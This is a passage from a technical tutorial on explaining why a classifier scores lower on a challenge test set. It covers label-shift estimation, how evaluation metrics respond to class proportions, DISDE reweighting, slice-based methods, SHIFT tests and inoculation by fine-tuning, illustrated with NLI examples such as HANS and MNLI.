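The evaluator counts the classifier's answers on the new data, takes the rates from held-out labelled data and solves the equations for the proportions Q(j). Lipton and colleagues developed the method for modern classifiers and proved that the estimate converges to the truth as the data grow. They also acknowledge a version from epidemiology published in 1966. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, but every label in the new data must occur in the training data, and the matrix must be invertible. With two labels, this means that the classifier must answer "positive" at different rates for positives and negatives. The solution is then

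share of positives = (share of positive answers − false-positive rate) / (positive recall − false-positive rate).

The example classifier labels 30% of the diagnostic set positive. On the original test set, its true-positive rate is 60% and its false-positive rate is 5%, so the estimated share of positives in the diagnostic set is (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) = 45%. The true share is 50%. The estimate is close partly by luck, because the classifier produces more false positives and fewer true positives on the diagnostic set than expected from its original rates, and the two errors largely cancel.

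Because the denominator is 0.55, an error of 1 point in the share of positive answers becomes an error of 1.8 points in the estimated proportion. With more than two labels, the error bound that Lipton and colleagues derive grows as the smallest singular value of the matrix shrinks, which happens when the classifier barely distinguishes some labels. The method can produce negative proportions, which Lipton and colleagues set to zero when using the estimates to retrain a classifier.

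#### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the classifier's probabilities as well as its answers. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating the proportions and correcting the probabilities:

1. Start with the training proportions, Q_0(y) = P(y).
2. Correct the prediction for every new example x_k with the formula above, using the current estimate Q_s. This gives Q_s(y|x_k).
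3. Average the corrected probabilities over all N examples to get the next estimate, Q_{s+1}(y) = (1/N) Σ_k Q_s(y|x_k).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the example classifier always gives a 0.75 probability of "positive" when it answers positive and 0.095 when it answers negative. These probabilities match the shares of actual positives among its positive and negative answers on the original test set. If 30% of its answers on the new data are positive, the estimated share of positives rises from 20% to 29%, then 35%, then 39%, and settles at 45%.

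The confusion matrix gave the same estimate, as expected. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the confusion-matrix method is roughly equivalent to EM with probabilities reduced to this coarse form. Full probabilities also distinguish a confident answer from a marginal one. In the paper's experiments, using them made the mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

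EM was also more accurate overall in the 2002 experiments. On artificial data with 10% of examples in one class, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix method 18.1%, using a classifier trained on balanced classes. On the diabetes data, where the true share was 20%, the estimates were 24.8% and 31.3%. The confusion matrix method did better on the liver data, where it estimated 21.5% and EM estimated 24.6%. Correcting a classifier when class proportions haven't changed can slightly reduce its accuracy, so Saerens and colleagues recommend checking for a change first with a likelihood-ratio test. On the artificial data, the test detected every change in proportions and gave no false alarms in ten runs with unchanged proportions.

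#### Later improvements

EM depends on the quality of the probabilities, and neural networks are often overconfident. With uncalibrated networks, it can do worse than the confusion matrix. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that the usual remedy, temperature scaling, was not enough. It divides the network's raw scores z_i by a single number T, which leaves some labels systematically too probable. They added an adjustment b_i for each label, so that

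P(y = i|x) is proportional to exp(z_i/T + b_i).

Alexandari and colleagues fitted T and the adjustments on held-out data. With this calibration, EM outperformed the confusion-matrix methods on several image collections. They also replaced the label counts in step 1 with the average predicted probabilities on held-out data, so that EM estimates no change when there is none. Finally, they proved that the likelihood is concave, which resolves an earlier concern that EM might converge to an estimate that was only locally best.

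Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a different method, which accepts the classifier's most confident answers as they stand, then goes through the rest from most to least confident, correcting each with a running count of the labels so far. It relies less on exact probabilities because it counts only each example's top label. It consistently beat EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images. The researchers simulated the shifts, so the result shows how well the method works when its main assumption is true.

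The correction can give mixed results on real data. In the breast-tumour study, Liu and colleagues applied EM after restricting their classifier to the five shared subtypes. On the smaller collection of patients, accuracy rose from 68.42% to 74.06% and macro F1 from 0.626 to 0.683. On the larger one, accuracy rose only from 79.74% to 80.65%, and macro F1 fell from 0.757 to 0.737, because the correction moved answers towards the most common subtype at the expense of rarer ones. Reports should therefore give the recall for each label alongside the corrected accuracy.

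### How common measures respond to proportions alone

Choosing another measure is often easier than correcting accuracy, but many popular measures also depend on label proportions. In the table, the first three numeric columns use the original recalls and vary only the share of positives. The last column uses the diagnostic recalls.

| Measure | 5% positive | 20% positive (original set) | 50% positive | 50% positive, diagnostic recalls |
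|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.933 | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.650 |
| Precision | 0.387 | 0.750 | 0.923 | 0.750 |
| F1 | 0.471 | 0.667 | 0.727 | 0.563 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.448 | 0.600 | 0.587 | 0.327 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.650 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.740 |

The last row assumes, as before, that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

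Precision, the share of positive answers that are right, is 0.75 on both the original and the diagnostic set, because the diagnostic set's extra positives exactly offset its lower recalls. F1 understates the loss for the same reason. It falls by about 10 points between the two sets, but by about 16 points when both have equal numbers of positives and negatives.

The Matthews correlation, the two-label form of GLUE's R₃, hardly changes here between 20% and 50% positives. It falls sharply when positives are rare, despite its reputation for coping with uneven classes. Baygin and colleagues kept the positive recall at 80% and the negative recall at 90% while lowering the share of positives from 50% to 0.1%. The correlation fell from 0.704 to 0.074 and F1 from 0.842 to 0.016, while balanced accuracy stayed at 0.850. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives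 a less extreme case with the same recalls, in which the correlation falls from 0.70 to 0.56. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds that the correlation's dependence on a threshold can make it unstable under extreme imbalance.

#### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the class recalls, doesn't depend on label proportions as long as the recalls stay the same. In the example it falls by 12.5 points. This equals the within-label part of the gap when the calculation changes proportions first, because the diagnostic set is balanced.

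*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose "judges", the classifiers that decide whether a language model's responses break a rule. These judges are used to compare how often different models break it. If a judge has true-positive rate TPR and false-positive rate FPR, a true difference Δx between two models' violation rates appears as (TPR − FPR)Δx. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, so it ranks judges by how much of the difference they preserve. In one of the paper's cases, 8.3% of responses were violations. Judge A found 76% of them and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while judge B found 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B had higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but judge A had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

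Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulated judges had random recalls and false-positive rates, so many were worse than any judge a company would consider using. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. The ranking also applies to comparing violation rates. Someone for whom false alarms are especially harmful could reasonably prefer judge B.

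Balanced accuracy depends heavily on a few examples when one label is very rare. In the set by Glockner and colleagues, the 47 neutral pairs would make up a third of the score, so each would be worth 0.7 points. Balanced accuracy is also independent of label proportions only if nobody retunes the threshold. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) varied the share of positives from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. The best threshold for F1 moved from about 0.55 to 0.99 in one setting, and the best threshold for balanced accuracy moved by more than 0.55 in another. A diagnosis should therefore use the same threshold on both test sets.

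#### Area under the ROC curve

AUC doesn't depend on label proportions or the threshold, so it helps to identify when a classifier leans towards the common label. If accuracy falls and AUC doesn't, the classifier still ranks the examples as well as before, and a new threshold may be enough. In the table, AUC falls from 0.910 to 0.740, so the threshold can't be the only problem.

AUC is less suitable as the only score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that, for a calibrated classifier, AUC equals an average of accuracies over many label proportions, with the threshold adjusted to each. A classifier in use has one threshold and handles data with one set of label proportions at a time.

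Like AUC, average precision uses every threshold, but unlike AUC, it depends on label proportions. Baygin and colleagues kept the scores within each class unchanged and repeated every negative 99 times. AUC stayed at 0.866, and average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

### When the inputs within each label also change

Splitting the gap is arithmetic, so it works for any two test sets with the same set of labels. The corrected probabilities and the two estimation methods also assume label shift, which diagnostic sets usually violate because their builders choose unusual inputs.

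An evaluator with labels can compare recalls to test the assumption that inputs within each label have the same distribution in both test sets. Lipton and colleagues show that if this holds, the classifier's predictions within each label also have the same distribution in both sets. Recalls should therefore differ only by sampling noise. Suppose the original test set in the example has 1,000 examples and the diagnostic set has 200. The falls in negative recall from 95% to 85% (p < 0.001) and in positive recall from 60% to 45% (p ≈ 0.01) would both be very unlikely to occur by chance, so label shift alone can't explain the gap. Equal recalls would be weaker evidence for the assumption, because the inputs within a label can change without changing the error rate.

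Without labels, the evaluator can weight the original examples by the estimated ratios Q(y)/P(y) and compare their inputs with the new ones, as Lipton and colleagues suggest in an appendix. If the weighted inputs still differ by more than sampling error, label shift describes the change poorly. Sometimes the estimated label proportions are impossible. Half of HANS is labeled "entailment", but BERT gives that answer for about 92% of it, so the confusion-matrix method would estimate an entailment share above 100% unless BERT's entailment recall on MNLI were higher than 92%.

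When inputs change within labels, correcting the probabilities usually recovers less accuracy. In the bell-curve model, the lower threshold raised accuracy by about 5 points under pure label shift. If the two curves move to match the diagnostic recalls of 85% and 45%, the same threshold raises accuracy only from 65% to about 67%.

Researchers have proposed several weaker assumptions. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) uses one called relaxed label shift, under which the inputs for each label may change by at most a small distance ε:

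max over y of D(P(x|y), Q(x|y)) ≤ ε.

The calculation assumes that inputs with the same label have the same distribution in both datasets. Researchers who looked at the images judged that this may not hold even for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of the same ten kinds of image. It is even less likely to hold for a test set built to be unlike the training data. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes a weaker assumption, that only some feature of the input has to keep the same distribution within each label. A classifier that relied on that feature alone would have the same recall for each label on both datasets.

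Correcting for label proportions can help even when they are only part of the problem. *RLSbench* (2023) tested methods for adapting a classifier to new inputs when label proportions also changed. When the proportions changed severely, popular methods did worse than an unadapted classifier. Balancing the data and reweighting the final classifier by estimated proportions improved these methods significantly.

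Label proportions may also change by different amounts in different groups. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) models a disease whose frequency changes separately at each age, while symptoms stay the same for patients of a given age and diagnosis. An evaluator who knows the groups can split the gap within each group. When the groups are unknown, *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* treats each label as a mixture of hidden subclasses and estimates their proportions from unlabelled data.

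Subclasses also affect how to interpret the within-label part of the gap. Suppose 90% of the negatives in the original test set are easy and 10% are hard, and the classifier's recall is 99% on the easy ones and 59% on the hard ones, or 95% overall. If 35% of the negatives in the diagnostic set are hard, overall negative recall falls to 85%, as in the example, even though recall on each kind is unchanged.

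## Separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs by reweighting

Recall within a label can fall because the diagnostic set has a different mix of inputs, as with the easy and hard negatives above, or because the classifier does worse on the same inputs. To tell these apart, the evaluator has to compare the two test sets on inputs that occur in both. Sentences and images rarely fall into a few known kinds that could be counted, so Cai and colleagues train a domain classifier, an auxiliary model that estimates the probability that an input came from one set rather than the other. They use these probabilities to reweight both sets towards the inputs the sets share, and call the method Distribution Shift Decomposition (DISDE).

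### How DISDE splits the gap

Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of input x in the original and diagnostic distributions. The shared distribution S, used earlier for labels, gives each input a frequency

s(x) proportional to p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

This is zero for inputs that never occur in one of the sets. Let A_P(S) be the classifier's accuracy on this mix of inputs when the labels follow the original distribution, and A_Q(S) its accuracy on the same mix when they follow the diagnostic one. Then

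performance gap = [original accuracy − A_P(S)] + [A_P(S) − A_Q(S)] + [A_Q(S) − diagnostic accuracy].

The two middle accuracies cancel, so the three differences always add up to the gap:

- Original accuracy − A_P(S) is the familiar-input term. It is large when the inputs common to both sets are harder for the classifier than the original set's average input.
- A_P(S) − A_Q(S) is the changed-relation term. A classifier gives the same answer to the same input every time, so its accuracy on that input can differ between the sets only if the correct label differs.
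- A_Q(S) − diagnostic accuracy is the unfamiliar-input term. It is large when the classifier does badly on inputs that are frequent in the diagnostic set but rare or absent in the original one.

Nobody can draw examples from S directly, so the evaluator weights real ones:

1. Pool the inputs of both test sets and record which set each came from.
2. Train the domain classifier on part of the pool and apply it to the rest. Rotate the parts until every input has a probability from a model that had no access to it during training. Call this π(x), the probability that x came from the diagnostic set.
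3. Give each original example the weight π(x) and each diagnostic example the weight 1 − π(x). If the diagnostic set makes up a share α of the pool, divide every weight by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)).
4. Divide the total weight of the correctly classified original examples by the total weight of all original examples. This estimates A_P(S). The same calculation on the diagnostic set estimates A_Q(S).
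5. Repeat the procedure on resampled data to get standard errors.

The weights work because they give the two sets the same input distribution. For sets of equal size, π(x) = q(x)/[p(x) + q(x)], so multiplying p(x) by π(x) and multiplying q(x) by 1 − π(x) both give p(x)q(x)/[p(x) + q(x)]. An original example gets more weight the more it resembles a diagnostic one.

Importance weighting, a more traditional approach, weights each original example by q(x)/p(x) so that the original set resembles the diagnostic set. That ratio can be very large when p(x) is close to zero, and a few examples then determine most of the estimate. When the two sets are the same size, DISDE's weights never exceed 1.

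#### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment classifier is tested on reviews of three kinds:

| Kind of review | Share of original set | Share of diagnostic set | Accuracy in original set | Accuracy in diagnostic set | Share of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negation | 80% | 20% | 95% | 95% | 53% |
| One negation | 20% | 50% | 80% | 70% | 47% |
| Two negations | 0% | 30% | – | 40% | 0% |

The classifier's accuracy is 92% on the original set and 66% on the diagnostic set, a gap of 26 points. If the sets were of equal size, a perfect domain classifier would give a review a 20% probability of coming from the diagnostic set if it had no negations, 71% if it had one and 100% if it had two. Reweighting gives A_P(S) = 88% and A_Q(S) = 83%, so the familiar-input term is 4.1 points, the changed-relation term 4.7 and the unfamiliar-input term 17.2. Most of the gap comes from reviews with two negations,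 which the original set lacks.

If S is instead defined by the smaller of p(x) and q(x), the three terms become 4.5, 5.0 and 16.5 points. Cai and colleagues also found little difference between these two definitions on census data. They advise against keeping only inputs whose ratio of p(x) to q(x) lies within fixed limits, because the results depend on the limits.

The domain classifier's probabilities have to be accurate because the weights are computed from them. A quick check is whether the average probability over the pool equals the fraction of the pool that comes from the diagnostic set. The score also has to be an average over examples, so accuracy works but F1 does not.

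### Tests with known causes

Cai and colleagues first tried DISDE on census data, using shifts whose main cause they knew, and then applied it to satellite images. The table gives the resulting terms in percentage points, all with bootstrap standard errors below one point.

| Training data → target data | Familiar inputs | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
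| People up to 25 only → everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25 → everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Older → newer satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Older → newer satellite images, domain-adversarial training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first case, a model predicted whether people had jobs. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where the training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. The researchers had left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people with identical records could have different chances of employment in the two states. As expected, the changed-relation term accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training examples from Maryland. The terms alone would not have identified the missing variable,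 so an analyst would have needed to know something about employment to think of education.

The two age cases imitate a survey taken near a college campus. When the training data contained nobody over 25, accuracy on the general population was 66%, and almost all of the loss was in the unfamiliar-input term. Age was the most important feature for the domain classifier. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. The changed-relation term of zero does not show that the relation between input and label stayed the same for older people, because S contains only people up to 25. Any loss from such a change would have appeared in the unfamiliar-input term.

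When young people were merely too common in the training data, accuracy on the general population was 69%, and reweighting the existing data raised it to 80%. Cai and colleagues took the larger familiar-input term (2.0 points instead of 0.2) as a sign that reweighting might work. But the unfamiliar-input term was still more than twice the familiar-input term, and someone guided by the larger of the two would have paid for a new survey. The size of each input term is therefore a weak guide to the remedy. Checking directly whether the training data contains any examples of the neglected kind is also worthwhile.

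#### The satellite images

The satellite case tests a remedy that earlier researchers had found disappointing. A network is trained to classify land use from images taken before 2013, then tested on images from 2016 onwards, which have a different mix of regions. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) learns internal features that predict land use but make the older and newer images hard to tell apart. It should in theory work equally well on both, but it was no more accurate on the newer images than a network with ordinary training.

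Cai and colleagues ran the domain classifier on each network's last layer of features instead of the pixels. Ordinary training lost 7.4 points, all of them in the two input terms. DANN lost 7.0 points, but 5.3 of them were in the changed-relation term. The images and their labels were the same in both cases, so a change in the labelling rule can't explain the difference. DANN had probably given similar features to older and newer images that needed different labels.

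A changed-relation term therefore depends on which features the domain classifier uses. If those features leave out something that affects the label, the term can be large even when the rule for labelling complete inputs has not changed.

### Using the label in place of the inputs

The features can be anything computed from an example, including its label. If the label is the only feature, DISDE becomes a test for label shift, and the domain classifier needs no training because the label counts determine its probabilities. In the 80/20 case from the previous section, with sets of equal size, a positive example has a 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 71% probability of coming from the diagnostic set, and a negative example has a 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) = 38% probability.

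The three terms are then 4.1, 11.6 and 7.3 points, which add up to the gap of 23. The first and third total 11.4 points, the amount calculated earlier for label proportions. The second is the loss among examples with the same label.

When the label is held fixed, the middle term covers every change in the inputs within each label, including the appearance of unfamiliar inputs, so it is no longer specific to the labelling rule. An evaluator can divide the term further by also holding some input features fixed, provided that enough examples share each combination of label and features.

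### When the two sets hardly overlap

DISDE requires inputs that could have come from either set, and a diagnostic set may have almost none. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) tests how well a simple domain classifier, a logistic regression on word counts, separates pairs of datasets. Its AUC was 100% for HANS and MNLI. HANS's template sentences about doctors and lawyers are easy to recognise from their vocabulary. The AUC was between 97.3% and 100% for six sets of automatically generated NLI examples, some of which merely add a phrase such as "and true is true" to MNLI sentences. It was only 77.5% for film reviews that people had minimally rewritten to reverse their sentiment, so hand-edited sets can have more inputs that DISDE can compare.

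A model can do well on new inputs even when they are easy to tell apart from its training data. The same kind of domain classifier separated short film reviews from Yelp business reviews with an AUC of 99.8%, yet RoBERTa, after training on the film reviews, was 0.6 points more accurate on Yelp. A high AUC shows that DISDE has little overlap between the two datasets to use, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses on the unfamiliar inputs.

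The average weight helps to show how much the two sets overlap. When the sets are the same size, it is the same in both, apart from estimation error, and equals the sum of p(x)q(x)/[p(x) + q(x)] over all inputs. Doubling it gives an overlap score from 0, when the sets have nothing in common, to 1, when they have the same distribution. The score is 0.61 for the three kinds of review and about 0.90 for the 80/20 example with the label as the only feature.

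The effective number of examples,

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

shows whether a few examples dominate the weighted accuracy. If 990 of 1,000 diagnostic examples have a weight of 0.001 and the other 10 have a weight of 0.5, n_eff is about 14. The 95% interval for an accuracy near 50% would then extend roughly 26 points either way. The effective number can look reassuring when it shouldn't, though. If all 1,000 examples have a weight of 0.001, n_eff is 1,000 even though the domain classifier recognises every one of them as diagnostic. The average weight of 0.001 reveals the problem.

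A weak domain classifier causes the opposite mistake. If it gives every input a probability of 50%, the weights are all equal, so A_P(S) is the original accuracy and A_Q(S) is the diagnostic accuracy. The changed-relation term then accounts for the whole gap, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the labelling rule has changed. It is worth trying a stronger domain classifier before trusting a large changed-relation term.

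Other measures of familiarity cannot replace a domain classifier. In the 2021 experiments, RoBERTa's confidence barely distinguished HANS from MNLI (an AUC of 55.0%, where 50% is chance). A score based on how predictable each text was to the language model GPT-2 distinguished them with an AUC of 98.3%. But on examples built around antonyms, the predictability score had an AUC of 4.5%, so it nearly always rated them as more familiar than ordinary MNLI pairs. These examples repeat many words, and repetition makes text more predictable.

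### Comparing coarser features

Sometimes two sets differ completely in a feature that has no effect on accuracy. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features. One affects accuracy, and its values overlap between the two sets. The other has no effect on accuracy, but is always positive in the first set and negative in the second. Weighting on both features is impossible because no input could come from both sets, but using only the feature that affects accuracy works perfectly.

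Their method therefore replaces the full input with a few yes-or-no questions, called slices, such as whether an image is blurry. It reweights labelled examples until their slices match those of an unlabelled target set, then uses the weighted accuracy to estimate accuracy on the target. It assumes the relation between input and label is the same in both sets. An evaluator with a labelled diagnostic set can compare the estimate with the real score. If they match, the slices may account for the gap in accuracy, although errors that cancel out could also produce a match.

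Chen and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces, of which 1% were blurry in the first set and 30% in the second. Weighting on blur predicted accuracy on the second set to within 0.16 points, while weighting with a domain classifier was off by about 0.5. In a harder test, they predicted accuracy on MNLI from SNLI, with neutral and contradiction merged. For eight models, weighting on slices based on each model's predictions and uncertainty gave an average error of 1.6 points. The uncorrected SNLI accuracy was off by 3.0 points on average, and weighting with a domain classifier increased the error to 3.7.

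They also tried to predict accuracy on HANS. SNLI contains so few suitable examples that they first moved 1% of HANS into it. Estimates based on a single slice for word overlap were off by 16.9 points on average. Using slices for likely non-entailment, sentence structure and model uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding the domain classifier's predictions as another slice reduced it to 0.6.

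The estimate behind the last figure relied heavily on BERT-style models' results on a small labelled sample of HANS, because the domain classifier had learned to pick out the HANS pairs hidden in the SNLI data. This is a good way to predict a score on the rest of HANS, but it does little to explain why the score is low.

#### How a coarse feature can mislead

Consider DISDE with a single feature, whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. All HANS pairs have this high overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,419 such pairs among the 392,702 in the MNLI training set (0.6%), and 89% of those are entailments. Suppose the MNLI test set has the same proportions, and that BERT correctly classifies 97% of high-overlap entailments and 12% of high-overlap non-entailments in both the MNLI test set and HANS.

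S then contains only high-overlap pairs. BERT's accuracy on them would be 88% in MNLI and about 55% in HANS. Since its overall MNLI accuracy is 84%, the familiar-input term is −4 points, the changed-relation term is 33 and the unfamiliar-input term is 0. The only difference between the two groups of high-overlap pairs is that far more of them are entailments in MNLI, yet the 33-point term looks like strong evidence of a different labelling rule.

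Adding the label as a second feature assigns the loss to the correct term. High-overlap pairs without entailment become a separate group, rare in MNLI but half of HANS, and the terms become −4, 0 and 33. But MNLI's 9,815 development examples would include only six or seven such pairs, too few to verify that BERT's recall on them is the same in both sets. Coarser features can make the two sets appear to overlap without adding any of the missing examples.

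### Testing for a changed labelling rule

A more direct test for concept shift uses two domain classifiers. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains one on the inputs alone and the other on the inputs with their correct labels. If the labels make it easier to identify the dataset, the two datasets label similar inputs differently. The measure is

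D = log loss without labels − log loss with labels,

calculated on held-out examples, with equal numbers from each dataset. In theory, D is zero when only the inputs have changed. When the inputs have the same distribution and each has one definite label per dataset, D divided by ln 2 (about 0.69) is the share of inputs whose label has changed. A D of 0.07 would then mean that about 10% of the labels differ.

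Across 202 pairs of datasets, D was always higher for pairs with a changed labelling rule than for pairs with only changed inputs. Scores based on swapping trained models between datasets separated the two groups less well, with AUCs of about 0.8, because a model can fail on unfamiliar inputs even if the rule is the same.

Poor overlap limits this test too. D cannot exceed the log loss of the domain classifier without labels, which is zero for a perfect classifier. As Oda points out, a small D is therefore inconclusive when the inputs are easy to separate. For HANS and MNLI, D would be close to zero even if the datasets followed very different rules. In such cases, it is better to have annotators relabel a mixed sample, because people can apply the same guidelines to very different sentences.

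### Finding the groups that lose accuracy

DISDE's terms are averages over a whole test set, and a small average loss can hide a large one in some group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents SHIFT, a series of statistical tests that search for such groups. The analyst first chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss that matter, for example 5% of the data and 5 points of accuracy. The procedure then has two stages:

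1. Test whether any group of that size loses more than the chosen amount because of changed inputs, and separately because of a changed relation between input and label. One part of the data serves to find a candidate group, and the rest to test it.
2. If there is such a group, test whether a change in just a few variables is enough to explain its loss.

The researchers applied SHIFT to a model that predicts hospital readmissions. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it moved from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Changed inputs had affected a group containing 41.8% of the new patients, and accuracy for that group fell by 15.4 points. The number of previous emergency visits was the leading explanation both for the changed inputs and for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The researchers found that the two hospitals had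 extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test for changed inputs no longer found a significant loss of accuracy in any group.

In another case, a model trained on data from Nebraska predicted who had public health insurance in Louisiana. Its performance fell by 13.7 points on average and by 19.4 points in a group containing half the target population. Demographic variables were enough to explain the drop, so the researchers updated the model only for that group and only with those variables. The AUC for the whole population rose from 69.2% to 74.8%, compared with 73.0% after retraining for everyone on all variables. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so the targeted update may not be better overall. Its clearer advantage is that it leaves predictions for everyone outside the group unchanged.

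SHIFT is better at suggesting where to look than at ruling anything out. Its second stage assumes that a set of variables explains the loss, and keeps that explanation unless the data contradict it. With little data, many explanations survive, so the results are easy to misread. The first stage can also miss real problems. In one simulation, where a relation changed in a group making up about 8% of the data, it detected the change in only 56% of runs.

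The recommended minimum for SHIFT is 100 examples in the smallest group of interest, which would be half of a 200-example diagnostic set. Its second stage also requires named variables, although the first can work with numerical representations of text. Like DISDE, SHIFT can only compare the two sets where their inputs overlap.

Other methods divide the average loss among more than three causes. *Why Did the Model Fail?* treats the possible changes as players in a cooperative game and uses Shapley values to give each a share of that loss. A change's Shapley value is its effect averaged over every order in which the changes could happen. When a gap is split into two parts, one due to label proportions and one due to recall, this is the same as averaging over the two orders. The method requires knowing which variables cause which, and it does not handle inputs that occur in only one of the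 sets.

*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) has a similar-sounding purpose but compares two models instead of two test sets. In its example, a hospital replaces its model with one trained on images from another hospital's newer scanners, and the aim is to find out how much the error on the first hospital's own patients could change, and why. The paper assumes that the labelling rule is the same at both hospitals and derives an upper limit on the size of the change. The limit is the sum of four quantities: the gap between training error and true error for each of the two models, the difference between the two models' training errors, and a penalty for the change in inputs. These quantities limit the change but don't divide it into parts, and they can't explain why a single classifier scores lower on a diagnostic set. They are more relevant once someone has retrained the classifier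 and wants to know how the new training data has affected its performance on the original task.

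## Fine-tuning on a few challenge examples

Reweighting doesn't help much when the two test sets have almost no inputs in common, as with HANS and MNLI. Inoculation by fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this problem by training the model a little further on diagnostic examples and measuring how much of the gap disappears. If a hundred examples are enough to close the gap, the model probably failed for lack of suitable training data rather than lack of ability.

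### The procedure

1. Split the challenge set into a small training part and a test part.
2. Train the model on the original training data and measure its accuracy on both test sets.
3. Continue training on a few challenge examples. Stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five epochs (passes through the examples).
4. Measure accuracy on both test sets again.
5. Repeat from the model of step 2 with different numbers of challenge examples.

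Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 1,000 challenge examples. Each larger sample included all the smaller ones, so differences in results between sample sizes did not come from drawing a new sample each time. They used the original development set to decide when to stop training, both to avoid using more challenge examples and to check that the model had not forgotten its original task.

They also tried several learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model, and reported the one with the best challenge score. This slightly inflates that score, so it is better to choose the learning rate on challenge examples kept out of the final test.

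A convenient summary is

share of gap closed = (challenge accuracy after − challenge accuracy before) / (original accuracy before − challenge accuracy before),

reported with the change in original accuracy. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, provide an example. They changed one word in negated sentences from SNLI. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", although without "not" the entailment would run the other way. BERT scored 90.8% on SNLI and 2.2% on the negated pairs. After inoculation, it scored 90.5% and 90.0%. The share of the gap closed is 87.8/88.6, or 99%, at a cost of 0.3 points on SNLI.

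The method is unrelated to "inoculation prompting", which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Inoculation Prompting* to stop a language model from picking up unwanted behaviours during training. They put an instruction to show the behaviour in front of the training examples, then remove it when the model is in use. A model trained on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", answered in English once the instruction was removed, often still in capitals. Work on inoculation prompting continues, for example in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), but it does not diagnose test sets.

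### Three outcomes

- The gap closes and the original score holds. The model can handle the challenge examples, so the original training data probably lacked something they contain.
- Neither score changes. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in the model, since exposure to the examples did not help.
- The original score falls, whether or not the challenge score rises. The two datasets seem to require different behaviour, perhaps because their label proportions differ or because one of them contains clues that the other lacks.

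Real results can also fall between these cases.

### Results on six challenge sets

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) introduced five of the six sets in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They examined 100 errors that a leading model had made on MNLI and sorted them by likely cause. Word overlap accounted for 29% and negation for 13%. They then generated a "stress test" for each of six causes and ran the tests on six models that scored between 63.5% and 74.2% on MNLI. Liu and colleagues used all but the antonym test to inoculate two other models, ESIM and DA.

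| Stress test | How it differs from ordinary MNLI pairs | Six models before inoculation | ESIM and DA after inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 47–58% | Gap almost closed, MNLI score holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 40–52% | Gap almost closed, MNLI score holds |
| Spelling errors | One misspelt word in the hypothesis | 51–68% | Little change |
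| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 48–64% | Little change |
| Numerical reasoning | New pairs made from algebra problems | 21–31% | Gap closed, MNLI score falls |
| Antonyms | One word replaced by its opposite | 6–36% | Not run |

ESIM needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap on the word overlap and negation tests. That is less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, so Liu and colleagues conclude that these tests target an omission in the training data that is easy to fix.

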